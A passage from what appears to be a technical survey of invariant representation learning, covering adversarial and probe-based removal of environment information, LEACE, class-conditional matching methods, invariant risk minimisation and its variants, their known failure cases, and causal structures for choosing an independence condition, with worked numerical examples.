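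In practice, adversaries are usually neural networks, which can also miss information that the features still contain, though the problem is milder. They train on limited data, and because the features change at every step, an adversary may be responding to features that the extractor no longer produces. The extractor also trains against one particular adversary, so it can encode the information in a form that the adversary can't detect. A very high adversary loss doesn't show that the information is gone either. If an adversary choosing between two environments is wrong 90% of the time, swapping its answers would make it right 90% of the time.

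Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, use an adversary to remove information about conditions such as the patient or the experiment. The adversary is usually a logistic regression whose input is a reconstruction of the original data from Z. They acknowledge that such a restricted classifier captures only part of the information, but found that it often worked better because its training signal was less noisy. That may be a good trade, but the classifier gives only a lower bound on the information, and lowering that bound need not lower the information itself. The result therefore needs a separate check.

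### Checking with a fresh probe

The usual check is a *domain probe*, a new classifier trained to predict the environment after the main training has finished, so the extractor has had no chance to adapt to it. The researcher freezes the representation, discards the old adversary, trains the probe on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. Ganin and colleagues used a linear classifier or a deeper network as the probe, and converted its error rate ε into 2 · (1 − 2ε), the distance that Ben-David and colleagues used for their text data. The probe's cross-entropy also gives a new lower bound on I(Z;E), by the same derivation.

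A probe can therefore prove that information about the environment remains, but not that it has gone. Logistic regression, for example, fails as a probe on environments A and B for the same reason it fails as an adversary. Trying several probes, including some more powerful than the adversary, makes the check more convincing. The probe should also be at least as flexible as the label classifier, or the classifier might use environment information that the probe cannot find. Ganin and colleagues place a similar requirement on the adversary because their theoretical guarantee depends on it.

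### Exact removal, for linear classifiers only

In 2023, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues presented LEACE, which transforms an existing representation Z so that, provably, a linear classifier can learn nothing about the environment from it. The proof relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess if and only if the mean of Z is the same in every environment.

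LEACE makes the means equal in four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean from Z.
2. Rescale and rotate Z so that its features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. This is called whitening.
3. Find the directions in which the whitened features are correlated with the environment, and set Z to zero along them. With k environments, there are at most k − 1 such directions.
4. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

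Whitening ensures that the method changes Z as little as possible, in average squared distance, among all affine transformations that equalise the means. The calculation has a closed form, so it needs no adversary or further training.

After LEACE, environments can still differ in everything except their means. LEACE leaves environments A and B unchanged because their means are already equal, so a small neural network could still separate them perfectly. Even a single threshold on Z can do better than chance if it is chosen for accuracy rather than cross-entropy. For example, guessing A whenever Z is above 0.5 is right 69% of the time. Further nonlinear layers applied after LEACE can also recover such information.

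Using LEACE to make the mean representation equal across environments can remove useful information when label frequencies differ between them, because it then distorts features that indicate the label. Enforcing marginal independence can cause the same problem, which methods for class-conditional independence are designed to avoid.

### Matching within each class

When labels are available in every training environment, the simplest approach is to apply any of the distances above to one class at a time. *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representation* (2018) proposed an early method of this kind. Li and colleagues train a separate adversary for each class, using only examples of that class, so it cannot use differences in class frequency between environments.

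Splitting the data by class leaves some adversaries with few examples, which they can memorise. Li and colleagues therefore add one more adversary that receives all classes, with weights that make each class count equally in every environment. In an environment where 80% of examples have label 1 and 20% have label 0, the weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. This adversary would not be enough on its own. In the coloured digits, colour is marginally independent of the environment and the labels are already balanced, so only the adversaries for single classes can detect a representation that contains only colour.

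According to *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023), the method needs L + 2 classifiers for L classes, one for the labels and L + 1 as adversaries. This becomes unwieldy with hundreds of classes.

**Adversaries that receive predictions.** In domain adaptation, the test environment has no labels, so nobody can sort its examples by class. *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Long, Cao and colleagues, 2017) uses the network's own predictions instead. Its method, CDAN, gives a single adversary every product of a feature and a predicted class probability. If the features are (2, 5) and the predicted probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the adversary receives (1.8, 4.5) for the first class and (0.2, 0.5) for the second. When the network is confident, the products for the predicted class are close to the original features and the others are close to zero,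 which makes it easier to compare environments class by class. If there would be more than 4,096 products, CDAN uses random combinations of them. A variant gives more weight to examples with confident predictions.

Despite its name, CDAN does not enforce class-conditional independence. Its adversary receives the features Z multiplied by each predicted class probability. If the features are 2 and 5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the products are (1.8, 4.5) and (0.2, 0.5). Because the probabilities add up to 1, summing the products gives back Z. The predictions are also computed from Z, so the products contain exactly the same information about the environment as Z does. An ideal adversary would therefore enforce marginal independence, as in Ganin and colleagues' method, although the products help a limited adversary detect differences between classes.

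*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) corrects for differences in class frequency between the training and test environments. It weights each training example by the frequency of its class in the test environment divided by the frequency of that class in training. If the classes also occupy separate regions of the representation, matching the weighted training distribution to the test distribution makes the representation independent of the environment within each class.

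The label frequencies in the test data are unknown, but if class-conditional independence already holds, they can be calculated from the classifier's error rates and its predictions on the test examples. Suppose a classifier is right 75% of the time in each class, the training labels are balanced, and the classifier predicts label 1 for 65% of the test examples. If p is the true share of label 1, then 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.65, so p = 0.8. Label 1 gets a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and label 0 a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In practice, the method has to estimate these weights while it is still learning the representation.

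If the label is a number, such as a patient's age, the examples cannot be sorted into classes. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) proposes a kernel penalty called CIRCE for this case. Before the network is trained, a regression predicts kernel features of the environment E and the label Y from Y alone. The residual is the part of these features that Y does not explain. During training, the penalty is the size of the covariance between this residual and kernel features of the representation Z. The covariance is zero if Z is independent of E given Y and, with rich enough kernels, only in that case. The regression does not involve Z, so it needs to run only once, whereas earlier kernel measures needed a new regression each time the representation changed.

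The coloured digits show why the residual has to include the label. If the environments are coded as 0 and 1, the residual without the label is E − 1/2. Its covariance with "the image is red" is 0.025 within class 1 and −0.025 within class 0. These average to zero, so the penalty would miss the colour. Multiplying the residual by +1 for label 1 and −1 for label 0 makes the covariance 0.025 in both classes, so the two no longer cancel.

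**Optimal transport.** Nguyen and colleagues published a more recent penalty in June 2026. For each class and each pair of environments, it measures how far the representations from one environment would have to move to match those from the other:

W(P, Q) = min over pairings γ of [ average ‖z − z′‖² + ε · KL(γ ‖ P⊗Q) ]

A pairing γ specifies how much of each point in P goes to each point in Q. The second term favours pairings that spread each point in P over several points in Q, which makes the minimum easier to compute. Without that term, the distance between environments A and B is 1, because the pairing that gives the minimum moves every point by exactly 1.

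The network contains six sub-networks, called experts, and a router that decides how much each expert contributes to a prediction. The penalty applies mainly to classes and environments that the same expert handles, so environments with little in common need not match. On the pairs that the router selected, differences within classes fell from 0.234 in a control model to 0.096, which is a large reduction but not full independence. The penalty slows training. A thousand steps took 1,286 seconds with optimal transport and 440 with MMD, compared with 210 for a similar mixture of experts without the penalty. Predictions require the same amount of computation with either penalty, because the network uses it only in training.

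### Which conditions can be tested at all

Marginal independence between the representation Z and the environment E can be tested in principle. Gretton and colleagues designed MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, and with enough data it detects any fixed difference. If the label Y has a few classes, class-conditional independence can be tested the same way within each class. Another option is to train a probe to predict E from Z and Y, since H(E | Y) minus the probe's cross-entropy is a lower bound on I(Z;E | Y).

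Predictive invariance, Y ⟂ E | Z, is harder because it conditions on the representation, which is usually continuous. In 2020, Shah and Peters proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no test of conditional independence works in general when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which conditional independence holds, then it detects a violation at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which conditional independence fails, however large the sample, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

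Predictive invariance is hard to test when the representation Z is continuous, because the fine details of Z can encode the label. If Z violates predictive invariance, changing its twentieth decimal place to record the label makes Z determine Y. Predictive invariance then holds exactly, yet the data look almost the same. No test can rule out every such code from a finite sample. A test can have power only under further assumptions, such as label probabilities changing smoothly with Z, so that examples with similar representations are comparable.

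The result does not affect marginal independence, which has no conditioning variable. It affects class-conditional independence only when the label is continuous. CIRCE was designed for that case, and its regression step relies on a smoothness assumption of this kind. A probe also cannot reliably measure violations of predictive invariance. The violation is H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, E). Estimating each term requires a trained classifier, and each estimate can be too high, so their difference can be wrong in either direction. Invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method for predictive invariance, instead aims for a classifier on top of Z that is optimal in every training environment at once.

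## How does invariant risk minimisation work, and where does it break down?

*Invariant causal prediction*, which Peters and colleagues introduced, makes predictive invariance testable by assuming that the label is numerical and depends linearly on some of the measured variables, with noise that has the same distribution in every environment. Z is then a subset of these variables instead of a learned representation.

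### Testing every subset of variables

The method has three steps:

1. For each subset of the variables, including the empty one, fit a linear regression that predicts the label from that subset.
2. Test whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same in every environment, and reject the subset if they are not.
3. Return only the variables that appear in every subset that passed.

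Suppose that X₁ causes the label and X₂ is an effect of it. Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance 10, and X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The variance of X₁ is 10 in environment A and 20 in environment B, and nothing else changes. With plenty of data, the tests come out as follows:

| Variables used | Best rule in A | Best rule in B | Error variance in A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 and 30 | Rejected |
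| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ | 10 and 10 | Passes |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.97 X₂ | 0.95 and 0.97 | Rejected |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.91 and 0.91 | Passes |

Two subsets pass, and X₁ is the only variable in both, so the method returns X₁. Ordinary training would use both variables, because adding X₂ cuts the error variance from 10 to 0.91. The resulting predictor would fail in a new environment where the link between Y and X₂ no longer holds. This risk can't be detected from the training data, because the link is the same in A and B, but taking the intersection still removes X₂.

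Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, then with probability at least 95% every variable returned is a direct cause of the label. This holds because the set of direct causes passes its test with probability at least 95%, and when it does, the intersection of the accepted subsets can contain only direct causes. The environments may differ in any way that does not change the mechanism that generates the label, and the method does not require knowing which variables changed.

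The guarantee also holds if the method returns no variables. This happens with a single environment, because there is nothing to compare and so the empty subset passes. Adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify with unlimited data.

Computation is a bigger obstacle for machine learning, because the number of subsets doubles with every variable and exceeds a billion with 30 variables. The method also needs measured variables that could plausibly be causes, which individual pixels are not. Arjovsky adds that if the assumed model is even mildly wrong, every subset may fail the hypothesis tests, leaving no useful predictor.

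### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the noise assumption fails. It is the same as the one above, except that the noise in Y also has variance 10 in A and 20 in B. The errors of the rule "predict X₁" then have different variances in the two environments, so invariant causal prediction rejects it. But X₁ is still the best prediction from X₁ in both environments, while the best rules that use X₂ change:

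| Variables used | Best rule in A | Best rule in B |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.95 X₂ | 0.98 X₂ |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂ | 0.05 X₁ + 0.95 X₂ |

*Invariant risk minimisation*, or IRM, therefore requires only that the best rule stays the same. It also replaces the subset of variables with a learned representation Φ, so it can work on pixels:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, subject to: w minimises Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

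Rₑ is the average loss, or *risk*, in environment e. Without the constraint, the objective is ordinary training with equally weighted environments. The constraint adds a second level of optimisation, because checking a candidate Φ means finding the best classifier on top of it in every environment. For a neural network, that would mean solving several training problems at each step.

### The gradient penalty and what it gives up

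Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty that a program can compute in one pass. They first restrict the classifier w to be linear, then use the gradient of the loss with respect to w to measure how far w is from optimal in each environment. For the usual convex losses, this gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal. It also avoids a discontinuity in the distance between w and each environment's own best classifier. Suppose that Φ multiplies the spurious variable X₂ by a small number c. Each environment's best classifier undoes this by multiplying by about 1/c, so the distance grows without limit as c shrinks, then drops to zero at c = 0.

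Shrinking Φ and enlarging w by the same factor would also make the gradient small without changing any prediction. To prevent this, they fix w at the number 1, so that Φ becomes the whole predictor. The result is IRMv1:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ] over Φ

The derivative measures whether multiplying all the predictions by the same factor would lower the loss in that environment. If the labels for the coloured digits are coded as −1 and 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the derivative is the average of (Φ − Y)·Φ. A rule that predicts c or −c from colour alone has derivative c(c − 0.8) where colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, and c(c − 0.6) where it agrees 80% of the time. At c = 0.7, the best value for the pooled data, these are −0.07 and 0.07, so the loss would fall in the first environment if c were larger and in the second if c were smaller. A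 rule that predicts 0.5 or −0.5 from shape has derivative zero in both environments.

The colour rule still has a lower training loss than the shape rule, 0.51 against 0.75 when summed over the two environments, and its penalty is only 0.0098λ. It therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective when λ is below about 24.

IRMv1 is weaker than the original constraint in two ways. Its penalty tolerates small violations. More importantly, it compares w only with rescaled versions of itself, whereas the original constraint compares w with every possible classifier on top of Φ. A predictor that always outputs zero passes the IRMv1 check in any environment, since rescaling zero changes nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the training loss to rule out such cases, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could satisfy the penalty and still have a low loss.

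### Comparing losses instead of classifiers

*Risk extrapolation*, or REx, is a simpler method from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Its main version, V-REx, penalises differences in the loss itself:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(f) + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

Here m is the number of training environments. If the loss is the error rate, a classifier that uses colour has losses of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training environments, with a sum of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025. One that uses shape has a loss of 0.25 in both, with a sum of 0.50 and a variance of zero. The V-REx objective is therefore lower for shape once β exceeds 80.

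A second version, MM-REx, minimises the worst weighted sum of the losses, where the weights add up to 1 but may be negative. Weights of 2 and −1 give colour an error of 2 × 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.30, the same as its error in an environment where it agrees with the label 70% of the time. The method is called risk extrapolation because it continues the trend from 90% to 80% beyond the training data. If negative weights are not allowed, the worst case for colour is 0.20, which is better than shape's 0.25, so training for the worst mixture of known environments, a common form of robust optimisation, keeps the colour.

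Equal losses are a reasonable sign of invariance only if the environments are equally difficult. In the example where the noise in Y has variance 10 in A and 20 in B, the correct rule has twice the squared error in B, so V-REx penalises it. Krueger and colleagues report that REx performs poorly on linear tasks of this kind, where IRM does better.

They found the opposite when the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour differed strongly between the training environments. At the strong imbalances they tested, IRM did better than chance in none of the 340 random hyperparameter settings for each type of imbalance, while V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of settings. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes V-REx as more stable than IRM in practice.

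### The objective in terms of information

Koyama and Yamaguchi prove that their maximal invariant predictor, which maximises I(Y; Φ(X)) subject to predictive invariance, minimises the worst-case loss over all possible environments under two conditions. The first, *controllability*, requires every possible environment to have a modified version, also possible, in which the rest of the input does not help predict the label once Φ(X) is known. In their example, a dog is photographed on grass, and a photographer could recreate the same wind and light in a studio with a green screen, where the background would not help identify the animal. For the coloured digits, the corresponding environment is the one where colour agrees with the label half the time.

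The invariance condition depends on which environments are possible. Discarding the background is a mistake if every animal will always appear in its natural habitat, because the background remains useful. If complete darkness is possible, even the animal's appearance has no stable relation to the label.

The second condition is that every other invariant representation is a function of the best one. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath and colleagues show how IRM can fail without it. They construct environments with two features. Each feature alone has a stable relation to the label, but the two together do not. A predictor based on the first feature has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the loss of one based on the second varies between about 0.455 and 0.50. If the training environments favour the second feature, exact IRM chooses it, even though the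 first has the lower worst-case loss.

Koyama and Yamaguchi propose training with *inter-environment gradient alignment*, which encourages the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's parameters to match across environments. If updates from two environments would change the predictions differently, the predictions still depend on the environment.

### Results on the coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on the original coloured digits, and Krueger and colleagues later ran their methods with the same hyperparameters. The accuracies are:

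| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Worst mixture of training environments | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 closed most of the gap between ordinary training and the best invariant rule, but it did not completely remove the influence of colour. For its most extreme outputs, the probability of label 1 still differed between environments, perhaps because few examples had such outputs.

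These figures depend on information that would not be available in practice. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random hyperparameters for IRMv1 and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test environments. Arjovsky and colleagues did not run this search for ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues cross out the affected results in their table for this reason. When they chose hyperparameters using only the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% on the coloured digits, IRM 51.8% and V-REx 52.1%. These scores are averages over holding out each of the three environments in turn, so they are not directly comparable with the 66.9%, but they show no advantage for IRM or V-REx over ordinary training.

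Kamath and colleagues repeated the original experiment 100 times with random hyperparameters and the squared loss. IRMv1 usually had a much lower test loss than ordinary training. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective on the training environments had a higher test loss than that of a model that always predicts zero. IRMv1 can therefore find a good solution to this problem, but the training data do not reliably identify it.

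### Too few environments

A combination of spurious features can appear stable even if each one is unstable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse this for a label of −1 or 1 and features with normally distributed noise. Given the label, the stable features have the same averages in every environment, while the averages of the spurious features depend on the environment.

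IRM can select spurious features if a combination of them has the same relation to the label in every training environment. Suppose two spurious features each have noise of variance 1. For label 1, their averages are (2, 1) in environment A and (1, 2) in environment B, and for label −1 the signs are reversed. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has an average of 3 or −3 and a variance of 2 in both. The same classifier based on the sum is therefore optimal in both environments and satisfies the IRM constraint exactly, with an error of 1.7%. If the only stable feature has averages of 1 and −1 and noise of variance 1, a classifier based on it has an error of 16%, so IRM selects the spurious sum. In a new environment where the averages for label 1 are (−2, −1), and the signs are again reversed for label −1, that classifier is wrong 98% of the time.

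A third training environment with averages (3, −1) would rule this out. The sum would then have an average of 2 instead of 3, and no other combination of the two features would have the same relation to the label in all three environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, for linear representations and apart from exceptional coincidences, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than spurious features. They also prove that with an equal number or fewer, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss.

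Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier proved a guarantee for linear regression that requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently diverse environments, where d is the number of input variables and r the number of independent features that the representation keeps. For d = 100, this means more than 52 environments if r = 50 and more than 199 if r = 1. They called the result pessimistic because two environments were enough in their digit experiment. That problem is unusually easy in this respect because it has only one spurious feature, colour. Kamath and colleagues prove that any two different environments of this type are enough for exact IRM to rule out colour.

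### A penalty near zero that guarantees little

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a model can have almost no penalty and still behave like ordinary training in a new environment. They construct one as follows:

1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each training environment and label, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples.
2. For an input inside one of the balls, output only the stable features.
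3. For any other input, output all the features, including the spurious ones.

The construction adds the classifier that ordinary training would choose on top of this representation. With many spurious features, almost no training example falls outside the balls. If there are 1,000 such features, one version of the construction departs from the invariant rule on fewer than one training example in ten trillion, so the penalty is tiny. No realistic dataset could distinguish this model from the correct one. But a new environment falls almost entirely outside the balls if it is a few times further from the training averages than examples typically are from their own average. The model then makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained one, and if the spurious features reverse strongly enough, it is wrong on at least about 97.5% of inputs.

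The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. A network would have to learn a sharp switch between two kinds of behaviour from almost no examples, which seems unlikely. The result does show that a low penalty doesn't guarantee good performance in other environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues extend it to REx and similar methods.

They also argue that if the training environments covered enough possibilities to exclude such models, ordinary training should work just as well. That is not always true because, as Krueger and colleagues note, the solution ordinary training finds depends on how much data comes from each environment. If nearly all the images come from environments where colour predicts the label well, the trained model will rely on colour, even if a few images come from environments where colour is misleading.

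### When IRMv1 selects the wrong predictor

The failure that Kamath and colleagues found requires neither unusual models nor limited data. They changed the rates in the coloured digits so that shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. Shape is now the better predictor in training as well as the stable one. They then calculated the squared-error losses of the best solution to each problem:

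| Method | First training environment | Second training environment | Test, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with unlimited λ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predict 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 depends on colour even more than ordinary training does, and increasing λ makes this worse, because the penalty measures only the effect of rescaling all the predictions together. When shape and colour both indicate label 1, the IRMv1 solution predicts 0.96, which is too high for the average labels of 0.95 in the first environment and 0.93 in the second. When shape indicates 1 and colour indicates −1, it predicts 0.29, which is too low for the averages of 0.38 and 0.50. Multiplying both predictions by the same factor would improve one and worsen the other by an equal amount, so the derivative of the loss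 with respect to that factor is zero in both environments. Exact IRM lets the classifier correct each prediction separately, and it excludes this solution because the best corrections differ between the two environments.

More environments do not help if colour disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in each, because the same solution satisfies the IRMv1 penalty in every one and has the lowest loss. Slavutsky and colleagues describe another penalty, CLOvE, which measures whether the model's confidence matches how often it is correct in each environment. A penalty like this should detect the problem, because the IRMv1 predictions do not match the average labels.

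The practical harm in this example is limited. Every rule in the table except the constant one chooses the label according to shape and so has 90% accuracy in the test environment. IRMv1 worsens only the predicted probabilities. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on images with these rates, IRMv1 lost its advantage and had about the same test loss as ordinary training.

Small errors in the estimated rates cause a separate problem. With exact rates in three environments, IRMv1 with unlimited λ finds the shape rule. Kamath and colleagues changed each rate by at most half a percentage point, to imitate the randomness of a finite sample. After that change, no useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly, and the solution became "always predict 0". In practice, λ must therefore be large enough to exclude colour but small enough to keep shape, and there is no known principled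 way to choose it.

*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports this collapse in trained models. With the usual penalty method, IRMv1 ended with a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in all three classification tasks. That is ln 2, the loss from giving each of two labels a probability of 50%. When the augmented Lagrangian method was used to enforce the constraint instead, the test loss on one version of the coloured digits fell to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for a model given only the stable feature. Both methods used the same objective, so the choice of algorithm accounts for the difference.

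### When the stable features determine the label

Because the labels in the coloured digits are noisy, colour contains some information about the label that shape lacks. Ahuja and colleagues report that IRM failed, and did no better than ordinary training, on a version where shape contains all the information in the image about the label.

They explain why with a stable feature and a spurious feature that both take the values 0 and 1. The label always equals the stable feature, and the spurious feature agrees with it most of the time, at a rate that varies between environments. Consider classifiers that predict label 1 if

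a · stable + b · spurious > (a + b)/2

Every such classifier with a greater than |b| makes no errors in any training environment. Zero errors is optimal, so all of these classifiers satisfy the IRM constraint, and adding environments rules out none of them. But with a = 1 and b = 0.9, an input with stable feature 1 and spurious feature −1 scores 0.1, below the threshold of 0.95, so it gets the wrong label. Only classifiers with b = 0 label inputs correctly for every value of the spurious feature.

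Ahuja and colleagues therefore add an *information bottleneck*, which favours whichever representation satisfies the other requirements with the least information about the input. In the example, the score with b = 0 takes two values and contains 1 bit. With b = 0.9 it takes four values and, if the spurious feature agrees 90% of the time, contains 1.47 bits. Both give perfect training accuracy, so the bottleneck selects b = 0.

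The bottleneck works only if the stable features in the new environment take values they also took in training. This is the *support* condition, and Ahuja and colleagues prove that without it no algorithm can guarantee success in linear classification. Suppose a single stable feature was always below −1 or above 1 in training, with a different label on each side. The true threshold could be anywhere in between, so an input of 0.3 could have either label. Linear regression does not have this problem, because data from part of a line determine the rest of it. This helps explain why the early guarantees for IRM, which concerned regression, did not carry over to classification.

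### When exact IRM succeeds

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a positive result that does not require linear relations or normally distributed data. They consider all environments in which the label has a fixed relation to certain stable features, while everything else may change. Exact IRM with continuous functions then minimises the loss in the worst of these environments if four conditions hold:

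1. Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
2. The training environments together cover every value of the stable features.
3. The representation has more dimensions than there are stable features.
4. For classification, at least two labels are possible at every value of the stable features. For regression, the label's probability density must instead be continuous.

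The second condition resembles the support condition. The third is easy to meet by making the representation large, and the fourth excludes the noise-free problems that Ahuja and colleagues studied. The first requires training environments diverse enough to expose every spurious relation, and whether they are is much of what a user would want to know. Toyota and Fukumizu do not know what would guarantee this condition in their general setting.

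Kamath and colleagues give a partial answer for inputs and labels with finitely many values. Suppose a few numbers describe each environment, such as the rate at which colour and label agree in the digits. If the probabilities are analytic functions of these numbers, so their behaviour over a small range determines them everywhere, almost any two environments are enough. If the functions are only continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because a relation that held in all of them can change outside their range.

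Toyota and Fukumizu's positive theorem is compatible with the failures above because it assumes an exact solution to the two-level problem. The construction by Rosenfeld and colleagues violates the constraint on a tiny share of inputs, and the IRMv1 solution that Kamath and colleagues found clearly violates it. Toyota and Fukumizu do not analyse IRMv1, so their theorem does not apply to the method that most researchers use.

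Recent work still uses the same two-level problem. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026), for example, adapts it to editing models that process both text and images. Other work addresses a practical requirement of all these theorems, that the data must already be divided into environments. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) develops a version of IRM for data without environment labels, building on a method that uses additional information about each example to learn the division and the representation together. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) instead works with data in the form of networks, such as molecules, and abandons IRM, partly because environments inferred by clustering may not match the real ones.

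## Which independence condition suits which kind of problem?

Domain-adversarial training aims for marginal independence, while invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims for predictive invariance, and a useful representation often cannot satisfy both. Wang and Veitch argue that the right choice depends on what causes what in the problem. They first define what an ideal representation would ignore, then work out which of the three conditions that representation would satisfy.

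### Counterfactual invariance

A *spurious factor*, in their definition, is a hidden cause of the input that does not cause the label but is statistically associated with it. Room lighting is an example in the retinal photographs. It changes the photograph but does not affect the disease, and staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight, who are more likely to have the disease.

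Write S for the spurious factor and X(s) for the input that would have resulted if someone had set S to s. A representation Φ is *counterfactually invariant* if

Φ(X(s)) = Φ(X(s′)) for all s and s′

The same eye then gets the same representation whether the light was on or off. Let C be the part of the input that S does not affect, such as the damaged blood vessels. A representation is counterfactually invariant exactly when it can be computed from C alone. Even a constant meets this condition, so the aim is to find the invariant representation that best predicts the label.

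The concept comes from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), which assumes that the spurious factor was recorded and therefore needs data from only one environment. Wang and Veitch assume that nobody recorded it, or even knows what it is, and use the environment labels instead. For this they need an assumption about how environments differ. A hidden variable U influences both the spurious factor and the label, and only the distribution of U changes:

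Pₑ(X, Y) = Σᵤ P(X, Y | U = u) · Pₑ(U = u)

The first factor in the sum is the same in every environment, so the disease damages blood vessels in the same way at every clinic. But the association between lighting and disease can vary in strength between clinics.

### Three causal structures

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Two rules are enough here to tell which variables are independent. In a chain such as clinic → disease → vessel damage, the two end variables are associated, but they become independent once the middle one is known. When two variables have a common effect, as in informative text → "helpful" vote ← generous readers, the causes are independent until the effect is known. Among reviews that readers marked as helpful, learning that the readers are generous makes it less likely that the text was informative.

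Wang and Veitch prove that every shift meeting their definition belongs to one of three families. These differ in the path that connects the environment E, the label Y and the unaffected part C:

| Structure | Path | Example | Condition that C satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | E → U → Y → C | Retinal photographs | Class-conditional independence |
| Confounded outcome | E → U → Y ← C | Helpfulness of reviews | Marginal independence |
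| Confounded descendant | E → U → C → Y | Medical tests | Predictive invariance |

**The label causes the input.** Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels that appear in the photograph. Vessel damage is associated with the clinic only because the disease is more common at some clinics, so among patients with the same diagnosis, the damage does not vary by clinic.

**A hidden influence acts on the label.** The task is to predict from a review's text whether at least one reader judged it helpful, and the environments are types of product, such as books and electronics. The spurious factor is how upbeat the writer is. If people who discuss books are more upbeat than people who discuss electronics, they may both write more cheerfully and vote "helpful" more readily. The type of product and C, the part of the text unaffected by how upbeat the writer is, are connected only through the vote,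 which is a common effect of both. C therefore has the same distribution for books and electronics overall, but its distribution can differ between them among reviews with the same vote.

**The input contains both causes and effects of the label.** Suppose a model predicts a disease from many medical tests, including blood work and body mass. Some tests reflect causes of the disease and others its effects, and patient demographics influence both in ways that vary between hospitals. C consists of the direct causes of the disease. These may be more common at one hospital than another, but patients with the same causes have the same risk at every hospital. Invariant causal prediction and IRM were designed for this structure.

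Wang and Veitch state their theorem for every counterfactually invariant representation, which is correct for the first two structures but too broad for the third. A constant representation is counterfactually invariant, but it violates predictive invariance whenever label frequencies differ between hospitals. For the theorem to hold in the third structure, the representation must also keep everything in C that bears on the label. The most predictive counterfactually invariant representation, which the method is designed to find, meets this condition.

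### Why the condition does not guarantee the invariance

The theorem shows that counterfactual invariance implies the matching condition, but a representation can satisfy the condition and still depend on the spurious factor. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both training environments of the coloured digits, a representation that encoded only colour would satisfy all three conditions, even though repainting a digit would change its representation. Cheng and Li (2026) similarly argue in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* that class-conditional independence constrains the distributions in the training data, not what would happen if someone intervened to change a feature.

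Enforcing a condition that does not match the problem's structure can do harm. Suppose that 20% of patients at clinic A and 60% at clinic B have retinopathy, and that vessel damage is visible in all of these patients and no others. A model trained in the ordinary way could rely on the damage alone and make no errors. Marginal independence forbids this because damage is three times as common at B. Now suppose that the light is on for 90% of the sick patients at A and 30% of those at B. The combination "damage is visible and the light is on" then occurs in 18% of photographs at both clinics, so marginal independence allows a model to use it, even though it depends on the lighting.

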